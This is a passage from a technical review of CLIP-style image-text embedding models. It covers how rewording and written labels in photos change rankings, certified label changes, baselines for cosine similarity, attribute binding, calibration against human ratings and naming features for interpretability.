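| Added full stop | 0.01 | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| Paraphrase | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.1 |

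The paraphrase changes the ranking three times as much as the full stop does, but the full stop has the higher brittleness because it hardly moves the embedding. The real results followed this pattern, and brittleness was highest for changes to punctuation and capitals. Most of the seven models treat upper and lower case alike, so the effect of capitals must come from the few that distinguish them.

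The index tends to produce this outcome because it divides instability by cosine distance. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance, so a vector that moves half as far has a quarter of the cosine distance. Suppose moving a query by a straight-line distance of 0.1 gives an instability of 0.2, and moving it by 0.2 gives 0.4. Instability is proportional to the distance moved, but the cosine distances are 0.005 and 0.02, so the index is 40 for the smaller edit and 20 for the larger. Dividing by straight-line distance instead would show whether punctuation really has an outsized effect.

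### Opening phrases matter less than content words

Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025), in *PRSM*, used captions such as "a photo of a young female academic" to search a collection of pictures of people. They changed different parts of each caption and counted how many of the top results stayed the same:

| Change to the caption | Top 100 in common | Top 1,000 in common |
|---|---|---|
| "An image of" becomes "a picture of" | 89% | 93% |
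| "An image of" removed | 79% | 85% |
| Synonym for the first attribute | 70% | 77% |
| Synonym for the second attribute | 74% | 81% |
| Synonyms for both attributes | 63% | 73% |
| Whole caption paraphrased by a language model | 64% | 73% |

Changing the opening phrase affects the category structure less than changing the words that describe the person. Some of the effect of changing those words may be legitimate, because few synonyms mean exactly the same thing.

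Schlegel and colleagues also report correlations below 0.04 between the complete rankings, even when the only change was from "image" to "picture". This is hard to reconcile with 93% of the top 1,000 staying the same, and the overlaps are safer evidence. The researchers may have correlated the lists of image numbers position by position, instead of correlating each image's ranks. If so, one image moving from the bottom to the top would push every other image down a place and could bring the correlation close to zero.

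Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, found a similar difference in the text embeddings. A prompt's embedding stayed very close to the original when the template changed or a synonym replaced an attribute word such as a colour. Using another name for the object, such as "man-eater" for "great white shark", moved some embeddings further. Such names are rarer and sometimes ambiguous, so these results don't separate the effect of wording from that of meaning.

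Average accuracy can hide the effects of rewording. *Highlighting What Matters* (2025) changed queries that began "Find me an everyday image" to begin "A photo". CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked the right image first for 33.7% of queries before the change and 33.8% after. But for one type of query the figure rose from 3.5% to 8.4%, and for another it fell from 6.8% to 4.8%.

### Paraphrases and image noise

*Visual Semantic Entropy* compares how changes to text and changes to images affect the embeddings of Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a recent model that can embed a picture and a question together as one vector. For each picture and question, the researchers made eight paraphrases of the question and eight copies of the picture with mild random noise, then measured how far each change moved the combined embedding.

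On a set of questions that require general knowledge, the mean cosine distance was 0.056 for paraphrases and 0.012 for image noise. On three other datasets, the cosine distance was also at least four times as large for paraphrases as for image noise. The difference is smaller in straight-line distance, where the first pair of distances corresponds to about 0.33 and 0.15.

These figures don't show that text is generally more fragile than images, because noise and paraphrasing have no common scale and the researchers chose to keep the noise mild. A second photo of the same bear, from another angle and in different light, might move the embedding much further than noise does. Pixel changes too small for people to notice can also mislead these models far more than random noise of the same size if they are designed to do so.

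The length of a movement also doesn't show whether any order changed. Both average movements exceed 0.125, the length that could flip the earlier bear, pig and banana triplet if the movement were in the worst direction. But in a space of 512 dimensions, a movement of 0.33 in a random direction typically changes that triplet's margin of 0.10 by only about 0.012. Paraphrases don't move embeddings in random directions, so determining whether an order changed requires measuring the margins.

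### Certifying a change between two prompts

Yang and colleagues calculate exactly where a label would change as an image embedding moves towards a new description. They start with two prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" (a Japanese dumpling) and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The embeddings of the two prompts span a plane. The method splits the image embedding into a part that lies in this plane, of length r, and a part z⊥ at right angles to it. It then rotates the first part towards the second prompt and leaves the other part alone:

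$$\gamma(\varphi)=r(\cos\varphi\,e_1+\sin\varphi\,e_2)+z_\perp$$

Here e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 in the plane, and φ is the angle. The result always has length 1. The difference between the scores of any two classes then has a simple form:

$$m(\varphi)=A\cos\varphi+B\sin\varphi+C$$

The numbers A, B and C depend on the image, the two prompts and the two class descriptions. Setting m to zero gives the angles at which the two classes are tied. Repeating this for every pair of classes divides the path into intervals in which the label can't change.

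Suppose a bear photo has a cosine of 0.30 with "a photo of a bear" and 0.27 with "a photo of a pig", and we move it towards "a photo of a pink bear". With A = 0.06, B = −0.09 and C = −0.03, the margin starts at 0.03 and reaches zero at 17.6°. If the full path is 26° long, the label changes from "bear" to "pig" 68% of the way along.

In the published gyoza example, the label changes to "samosa" 77% of the way towards "triangular" and to "dumplings" 63% of the way towards "a soft photo of gyoza". It doesn't change on the path towards "gyoza on a plate".

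The certificate is exact for this path, but real photos of increasingly triangular gyoza may not follow it. Yang and colleagues therefore collected sequences of images that gradually changed in one respect, and compared the calculated share of each path that kept its original label with the observed share. For generated pictures of pets, the two differed by 6.9 to 7.4 percentage points on average. A baseline that blended the first and last pictures was off by 10.2 to 18.1 points. When an image instead of a prompt set the end of the path, the error fell to between 3.2 and 6.7 points.

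On every dataset they tested, the version with an image at the end matched or beat the baseline. The version with only prompts usually did too, but for changes of background in real aircraft photos its error was 14.9 points, compared with 13.0 for the baseline. The evidence from real photos is weaker because the researchers used CLIP to help put them in order, so the sequences aren't independent of the model. Some perfect scores may come from sequences in which the label never changed.

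Yang and colleagues also derive a guarantee that allows a matching image and text to be up to δ apart. It holds when the margin exceeds δ times the distance between the two class descriptions. But no vector of length 1 can have a margin larger than that distance, so no image can meet this condition once δ reaches 1. Grassucci and colleagues found that matching pairs in a CLIP-type model were 1.15 apart on average. A smaller δ could still describe how far real photos deviate from the calculated path, but someone would have to measure that first.

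### Words inside pictures

If someone sticks a note reading "bear" on a banana, a CLIP model may classify the photo as a bear. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) traces this finding to Gabriel Goh and co-authors, who showed in 2021 that a handwritten label could make CLIP name the written word instead of the object. This happens because the image encoder has learned to recognise written words as well as objects.

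For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed everyday objects beside sticky notes with unrelated words on them. The 1,162 photos cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words. For comparison, the researchers made copies with the writing painted over. They then computed whether each photo's embedding was nearer to the object's name or to the written word, which is a triplet order with one image and two texts. They had chatbots choose between the same two words in a multiple-choice question.

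| Model | Correct with the word hidden | Correct with the word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, trained on LAION | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The version of OpenAI's CLIP used in the bear, pig and banana experiment placed most photos nearer to the written word than to the object. Across 99 image-text models, the notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. Larger notes lowered it more, but larger models weren't consistently more robust. Models with the same ViT-B/16 design scored anywhere from 68% to 92%, depending on which image-text collection they were trained on.

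The problem persists in CLIP models that researchers still use in 2026. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) traced it to particular attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Some heads in the late layers respond mainly to writing and others mainly to objects. When the researchers stopped the writing heads from passing on information from the picture, the average accuracy of five CLIP models on photos with added words rose from 57.7% to 76.7%, while accuracy on ordinary photos fell only from 81.5% to 81.1%. Reading words is therefore partly separable from recognising objects inside the encoder.

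Larger models that use CLIP as their image encoder can have the same weakness. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that a similar change to their encoders made several such models better at answering questions about pictures with misleading text. Other new models accept instructions along with the image. In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026), adding the instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?" made the image embeddings less affected by misleading text.

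### What a direct test of the triplet would need

None of these studies measured whether rewording or altering an input changes which categories are neighbours. Tran and Rossetto compared lists of images, as did Schlegel and colleagues, and *Visual Semantic Entropy* measured how far embeddings moved. Westerhoff and colleagues tested the order within triplets, but each triplet compared an object's name with an unrelated word. Yang and colleagues calculated which label replaces another, as when "samosa" replaces "gyoza", but not whether the nearest categories stay the same.

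Nguyen and colleagues measured category neighbours, but for the CLIP model they trained from scratch, they averaged each word's embedding over 80 prompt templates. Averaging gives a steadier estimate but removes the variation needed to test the effect of rewording.

A direct test would start with perhaps 20 wordings each for "bear", "pig" and "banana", once people had confirmed that the wordings kept the same meaning. The researcher would first use the same template for all three words, then vary the templates independently. The second step is a harder test because a shared template may move all three embeddings in much the same way and leave their order intact.

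Each combination of wordings gives one margin, and comparing the average margin with the spread shows how often a change of wording reverses the order. Suppose the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the average margin is 0.10, about one combination in 2,300 reverses the order. If the average is 0.03, about one in six does.

The test also needs many photos of each object, used individually rather than averaged. Some should show the object in an unusual setting, such as a bear on a plain background or a banana in a forest, to test whether the order depends on the surroundings. The researcher would count reversals separately for text-text, image-image, and image-text comparisons.

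The test should also include close comparisons, because rewording can reverse one in the figures from Xue and colleagues. "Dog" is nearer to "cat" than to "guide dog", but replacing "cat" with "domestic cat" makes "guide dog" nearer.

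## What a similarity score can be taken to mean

Wording alone can change which of two words is nearer, so a cosine similarity reflects more than meaning. We can learn little from a value such as 0.8 until we know what other pairs score in the same model.

### Unrelated names can have a cosine of 0.75

*When Text and Images Don't Mix* (Goodge, Hooi and Ng, 2024) compares the ten class names of CIFAR-10, such as "airplane" and "cat", with 1,850 names from ImageNet. Every name was put into the sentence "This is a photo of a ...". The average cosine between a CIFAR-10 name and the ImageNet names peaked at around 0.75, even though most of the names were unrelated. The cosine between a photo and its own class name peaked at only about 0.25. Goodge and colleagues found the same pattern in BLIP, another image-text model. The later figures from Xue and colleagues are also high, with a cosine of 0.89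 between "dog" and "pig".

The baseline also depends on the kind of text. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 for random pairs of captions, well below the 0.75 for class names. Part of the difference probably comes from the template sentence that all the class names share. A cosine of 0.8 is therefore slightly high for two class names in the same template and very high for two captions, and it would be extraordinary for a photo and a caption.

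### Generic items are close to everything

Levi and Gilboa examined CLIP's embeddings before the model scales them to length 1. The image embeddings form a thin ellipsoidal shell, the text embeddings form another, and neither shell is centred on the origin. The vectors in each shell therefore share a large component, which makes their cosine similarities positive whatever the images or texts are about.

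How much of this component an item has depends on its position in the shell. Levi and Gilboa define an item's conformity as its average cosine with all other items of its modality. On COCO, conformity had a correlation of 0.9998 with the item's cosine to the mean embedding. Algebra makes this nearly inevitable. If m is the mean of N embeddings of length 1, then for any embedding v

$$\frac1N\sum_{k}\cos(v,v_k)=v\cdot m=\|m\|\cos(v,m)$$

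The average cosine of 0.51 between captions implies that the mean caption embedding m has a length of about 0.71. A caption with a cosine of 0.8 to m therefore has an average cosine of 0.57 with other captions, and a caption with a cosine of 0.6 to m has an average of 0.43.

Levi and Gilboa use examples to support the claim that items near the mean are generic, which the correlation alone doesn't show. In these examples, high-conformity photos show common scenes, and low-conformity ones show distinctive people or objects. Captions from ClipCap, a program that tends to write trivial descriptions, also had higher conformity than captions written by people.

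They explain the pattern by how the loss treats common subjects. Several photos in a batch may fit the caption "a man on a surfboard", but the loss counts all except one as mismatches. Placing such a caption near the mean makes its similarities more even, which limits the penalty. When they moved all the image embeddings towards the origin, the loss fell for pairs that CLIP already matched correctly and rose for the others. The total loss was lowest near the embeddings' actual position.

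Images also differ in how close they are to text in general, which can cause errors. Goodge and colleagues used CLIP to detect anomalies, meaning photos outside a given set of classes. Anomalies with a high average similarity to the ImageNet names often passed as normal. The researchers corrected for this by also comparing each photo with its ten most similar ImageNet names, using normal photos as the reference. With nine normal CIFAR-10 classes, the chance of ranking a random anomaly as more anomalous than a random normal photo rose from 91.2% to 96.0%.

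A word's frequency can affect cosine similarity even when its meaning is constant. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression on embeddings from a text-only model, using pairs of word uses with the same meaning. Each doubling of a word's frequency lowered the cosine by about 0.01, so a word 1,000 times as common would score about 0.1 lower. The effect in CLIP may differ in size or direction, but this result is a reason to compare words of similar frequency.

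### Subtracting the mean can change the nearest word

Suppose the mean over a large vocabulary is (0.8, 0, 0) and the embedding of "bear" is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Three other invented embeddings compare with it as follows:

| Word | Embedding | Cosine with "bear" | Cosine after subtracting the mean from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thing" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| "pig" | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.77 | 0.58 |
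| "banana" | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.64 | 0 |

Before the mean is subtracted, "bear" is nearer to "thing" than to "pig", because "thing" points exactly along the mean and so is fairly close to every word. After the subtraction, "bear" is (0, 0.6, 0) and "thing" is (0.2, 0, 0), which are at right angles. The similarity that remains between "bear" and "pig" is the part that most words don't share.

The centred values have no fixed scale either, because they depend on the vocabulary used to compute the mean. If we average only "bear" and "pig" and subtract that average from both, the two vectors point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1. A mean over animal names would remove much of what animals have in common. Anyone who reports a centred cosine therefore needs to say which vocabulary they averaged.

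### Which colour belongs to which animal

A well-chosen baseline can't recover information that a score doesn't capture. For example, a CLIP score may not reflect attribute binding, which means linking each attribute to the right object. If a picture shows a red bear and a blue pig, CLIP may score "a blue bear and a red pig" as high as the correct caption.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested whether CLIP's encoders lose the information about which attribute belongs to which object, or whether they keep it but it is not reflected in the similarity between image and text embeddings. They used artificial scenes with two objects. In the first test, CLIP chose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. In the second, a linear classifier predicted an object's attribute from either the image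 embedding or the text embedding alone.

| Scenes | Correct caption chosen | Attribute predicted from image | Attribute predicted from text | Chance for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, coloured shapes | 56% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| PUG:SPAR, animals | 51% | 99% | 99% | 25% |
| PUG:SPARE, animals | 50% | 95% | 100% | 12% |

Random guessing gives 50% in the caption test, so CLIP hardly uses the binding there, even though each embedding contains it. In PUG:SPAR, an object's attribute depends partly on whether the object is on the left or the right, which gives the classifier a shortcut. Koishigarina and colleagues made PUG:SPARE to remove that shortcut, and they also tested the classifiers on object-attribute combinations absent from the training data.

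Chance is too weak a baseline for the text result, however. As a control, the researchers trained encoders only to recognise which attributes were present, without linking them to objects. A linear classifier still recovered the right attribute 85% of the time from these encoders' text embeddings and 66% of the time from their image embeddings. CLIP beats this control by 15 percentage points for text and 30 for images.

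Image and text embeddings can both encode binding, such as which colour goes with which animal, without it affecting their cosine similarity. Suppose the image embedding marks the pairing with 0.2 in one entry, while the text embeddings use a different entry, with 0.2 for the correct caption and −0.2 for the one with the colours swapped. If the image embedding has zero in the entry the captions use, and the captions have zero in the entry the image uses, the pairing adds nothing to either caption's score. Exchanging these two entries in the text embeddings would add 0.04 to the correct caption's score and subtract 0.04 from the other's.

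Koishigarina and colleagues apply a linear transform of this general kind to the text embeddings and train it on captions with swapped attributes. They report clear gains on COCO and two other tests of composition. The original training provides little signal for aligning the image and text embeddings in this way, since a batch rarely contains both a caption and a version of it with the attributes swapped.

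### The argument that no CLIP space can be ideal

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem lies in the geometry of the embedding space. They set out four conditions for an ideal space, covering basic content, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation. They conclude that no space of length-1 vectors compared by cosine can satisfy the condition on basic content together with any of the other three.

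Their proof for binding starts with pictures of two objects. An image of a bear and a pig should be similar to images of each animal and dissimilar to images of everything else. Kang and colleagues turn this into a quantity to maximise, and find that the best embedding is the sum of the two single-animal embeddings, scaled to length 1. They then assume that an attribute moves an object's embedding towards the attribute's text embedding, by an amount that doesn't depend on the object. With i for image embeddings and t for text embeddings, the red bear and blue pig have an embedding proportional to

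$$(1-\delta)(i_{\text{bear}}+i_{\text{pig}})+p\,t_{\text{red}}+q\,t_{\text{blue}}$$

Here δ is small, and p and q are the sizes of the two movements. A blue bear and a red pig give exactly the same sum, so the two pictures have the same embedding.

These premises are stronger than the conditions themselves. The first step of the proof assumes that the embeddings of all the concepts add up to roughly zero, on the grounds that random vectors point in all directions. The average of many random vectors is near zero, but the sum of 100 random vectors of length 1 has a typical length of 10.

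The condition for basic content requires only that some similarities exceed others, so an embedding can meet it without maximising Kang and colleagues' chosen quantity. Starting from their solution, we could add a tiny component to the embedding of the picture of a red bear and blue pig, and its opposite to the embedding of the picture with the colours swapped. A small enough change would preserve the required inequalities, but the two pictures would no longer have the same embedding. Adding matching components to the caption embeddings would make the correct caption score higher for each picture. Kang and colleagues argue that random disturbances don't affect their result, but this component would be systematic.

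The argument about negation has a similar weakness. Kang and colleagues conclude that "not bear" must be the exact opposite of "bear". This would make "not bear" and "not pig" only as similar as "bear" and "pig", although they should be more similar because both describe almost everything. Adding the same component to every negated vector avoids this problem. Let "bear" be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "pig" be (0.8, −0.6, 0), and form each negation by reversing the word's vector, adding 1 to the last entry and rescaling to length 1. The negation requirements then hold for these words. The cosine is 0.28 between "bear" and "pig", 0.64 between "not bear" and "not pig", and −0.71 between "bear" and "not bear".

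The proof therefore doesn't establish that an ideal space is impossible, though it does describe a failure that real CLIP models show. The repair that Kang and colleagues propose also works fairly well. They keep a vector for every word fragment and every image patch, and compute the cosine between each fragment and each patch. In the resulting table, they replace the rows for words such as "left of" with fixed random patterns. A small network then reads the table and gives a score. These are the results for CLIP ViT-B/16, with the network trained on COCO:

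| Test | Usual cosine | Table of cosines | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of shapes in CLEVR | 20.2% | 39.9% | 25% |
| Positions of objects in WhatsUp | 30.5% | 63.7% | 25% |
| Positions of objects in COCO | 48.9% | 72.4% | 50% |
| Negation in COCO | 41.5% | 48.6% | 25% |

The method loses one of CLIP's practical advantages, because a single stored vector per image is no longer enough for a search. It also doesn't show whether one vector could have been enough. Kang and colleagues say that projecting the embeddings again can't repair them, but the gains from Koishigarina and colleagues' linear transform suggest that a new projection can help with binding.

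### When cosine values are arbitrary

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more basic objection. It studies recommendation models that give each customer and each product a vector and predict interest from the dot product of the two. Multiplying one entry of every product's vector by a constant and dividing the same entry of every customer's vector by that constant changes the cosines between products but none of the predictions. The two arrangements of "bear" and "pig" likewise differed but had the same image-text scores.

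Whether training leaves this freedom to rescale depends on its regularisation, a penalty that discourages large numbers. If the penalty applies only to the result of multiplying the model's two matrices, all such rescalings are equally good. In one case, Steck and colleagues could choose a rescaling that made the cosine between any two different products zero. If the penalty applies to the customer and product vectors separately, the solution is unique except for rotations. Steck and colleagues add that even a unique cosine may not be meaningful.

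The first case doesn't apply directly to CLIP, which computes its loss from cosines, as Steck and colleagues recommend. But the dispute over misalignment showed that real image-text scores only loosely constrain the similarities within each modality, so part of the warning still applies to the cosine between "bear" and "pig".

The objection is stronger for vectors taken from inside the encoder or from before the final scaling, because the loss doesn't compare those vectors by cosine.

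### Matching scores to human ratings

Even a well-determined score must be converted before it can stand for a human judgement. In *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image—Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models*, Gambetti and Han (2026) asked 60 people how well long descriptions matched pictures. Of the 25 descriptions, ten were correct, ten came from other pictures, and five had been partly altered by a language model. Each item received about 51 usable ratings, which the researchers averaged and rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

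The raw cosines from JinaCLIP, a model that accepts long texts, correlated at 0.92 with the ratings. They still differed from the ratings by 0.32 on average because they covered a much narrower range. A 0.1 increase in cosine corresponded to an increase of about 0.27 in the rating.

Gambetti and Han then converted each cosine s into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha s+\beta)}}$$

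They chose α and β by training on matching and mismatched pairs, without using the human ratings. The average error fell to 0.08, and the correlation was 0.93. The conversion can't change the order of the items when α is positive, so the improvement comes entirely from the scale. Stretching the raw cosines to run from 0 to 1 had already reduced the error to 0.11.

They also tried transforming the embeddings before the conversion, which reduced the modality gap (the distance between image and text embeddings). The correlation with human ratings then fell to between 0.65 and 0.82, and the error was 0.18 to 0.20. Some of these versions had less systematic offset at a fixed cut-off, but their individual scores were no more accurate.

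Gambetti and Han tested only 25 items and call their results exploratory. Twenty were either correct descriptions or descriptions of a different picture, and a model can get a high correlation by separating those two groups. The other five, which were altered descriptions, are more informative about intermediate scores but are too few to establish what a score of 0.6 means. The conversion applies only to image-text scores from this model on this kind of material, and can't be used to interpret a cosine between two words.

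### Naming features by similarity to words

Interpretability researchers use the shared space to describe in words what an image encoder has learned. The simplest method labels a direction in the space with the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it. Because generic words are close to everything, the label can be misleading unless the method corrects for each word's baseline similarity.

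Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, describe an image as a weighted sum of a few words. Their vocabulary has 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, all common in captions. They subtract the mean image embedding from the images and the mean word embedding from the words, rescale the results, and find the weights w that minimise

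$$\|Cw-z\|^2+2\lambda\sum_j w_j,\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

Here z represents the image and the columns of C represent the words. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second makes most of the weights zero. A word therefore appears because it helps explain how this image differs from the average image, given the other words selected. When Bhalla and colleagues did not subtract the average, their results got worse on all three measures.

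The reconstructed embeddings kept much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, but their cosine similarity to the originals was low, often no higher than when the embeddings were reconstructed from a vocabulary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues interpret the missing part as mostly noise. It could also include meaning that a short list of words can't express. For example, a list containing "red", "blue", "bear" and "pig" doesn't show which animal is red.

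Changing the embeddings or looking at the photos gives better evidence for the names. When the researchers removed the words for glasses, accuracy at recognising glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. Their method also linked monarch butterflies in ImageNet with "lilac flowers", and they found purple flowers in nearly half of the photos they checked.

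Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, label CLIP's attention heads with text descriptions. CLIP's image embedding is a sum that includes a contribution from each head, so they can compare each contribution with text. For each head, they search 3,498 descriptions for the one whose dot product with the head's output varies most from image to image. They then remove that description's direction and repeat the search.

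Using the variation in scores across images avoids the problem of a high baseline. Suppose a head's score for "a photo" is 0.30 for every image, while its score for "red" ranges from 0.05 to 0.25. Choosing the description with the highest average score would name the head "a photo" instead of "red", the correct name. Several heads received consistent descriptions, such as colours, shapes, numbers or letters.

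With 60 descriptions per head in the last four layers, the reduced embeddings reached 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet, against 75.3% for the full model. Descriptions written for the purpose worked better than common English words or random directions. Gandelsman and colleagues also removed the heads they had linked to places and tested the model on images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. For CLIP ViT-L/14, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%, while the best of five random removals of ten heads reached 57.7%. In a larger model, removing the place heads raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

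Some heads had no clear role. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) attributes this partly to heads that encode several concepts, and divides their contributions by neuron. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) scores how well a head's descriptions fit a single label, which helps identify labels that only a few of the descriptions support. There is independent evidence that some heads read letters, since Liu and colleagues reduced errors from misleading writing by suppressing such heads.

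Names are less reliable for the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) names each direction after the word with the highest cosine to it, and notes that this depends on images and texts sharing the same directions. Lee, Kwon and colleagues tested that assumption in *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026). They trained separate autoencoders on image and text embeddings, then found the image direction and the text direction that best identified each of 65 kinds of object. The average cosine between the two directions for the same kind of object was only 0.49.

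The correct word may still have the highest cosine, but at 0.49, another word could score higher. Lee and colleagues instead match directions that become active for the same image-caption pairs. This ranked the right caption first for 16.0% of photos, compared with 6.1% when one autoencoder was used for both modalities. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) similarly names features by the words that activate them most and compares those words with the images that activate them most. One feature responded to images of British currency, buildings and food, but mostly to city names among words, so a name based on either list alone would have been too narrow.

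### What ranks and contrasts preserve

There is still good reason to trust large score differences between suitable alternatives, because the contrastive loss depends on differences between scores and zero-shot classification succeeds by ranking them. The choice of alternatives determines which unwanted effects cancel when their scores are compared.

When several captions are compared for one photo, the photo's general closeness to text doesn't affect their ranking, but a generic caption can still have an advantage. When several photos are compared for one caption, how generic the caption is no longer matters, but a photo that is close to text in general can have an advantage.

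Comparing two photos with two captions removes both effects. In the invented scores used earlier to explain the loss, the bear photo had cosines of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with the pig caption. The pig photo had 0.22 with the bear caption and 0.28 with its own. The combined contrast is

$$(0.30-0.25)-(0.22-0.28)=0.11$$

Suppose a photo of a bear and a photo of a pig have embeddings x and x′, and their captions have embeddings y and y′. The sum of the dot products for the two matched pairs, minus the sum for the two mismatched pairs, equals (x − x′) · (y − y′). Adding one vector to both photo embeddings and another to both caption embeddings leaves this value unchanged, provided the embeddings aren't rescaled afterwards. A positive value supports the claim that the model links each animal with its own caption more than with the other's, but it doesn't measure how similar a bear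 is to a pig.

A useful first check on the similarity between two words is to count how many random pairs score at least as high. Suppose the cosines between names average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and roughly follow a bell curve. About one random pair in 21 would then reach 0.8, the cosine between "bear" and "pig", so about 90 of 1,850 names would be at least as close to "bear" as "pig" is. If the cosines between captions average 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.10, only about one random pair in 500 would reach 0.8.

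Stronger claims need different checks:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| "Bear" is especially close to "pig" in this model | "Pig" ranks high among names of similar frequency in the same template, and stays high with other wordings and after subtracting a mean from a stated vocabulary |
| The closeness isn't an accident of one model | Models trained separately, on other data, give the same order |
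| A caption describes a picture correctly | It scores higher than captions with the same words but swapped attributes or positions |
| A score of 0.8 means that people would see a good match | New ratings agree with it, including ratings of partly correct descriptions |
| A feature represents bears | It responds to varied photos of bears and to texts about them, and removing it harms the recognition of bears more than removing a random feature of similar size does |
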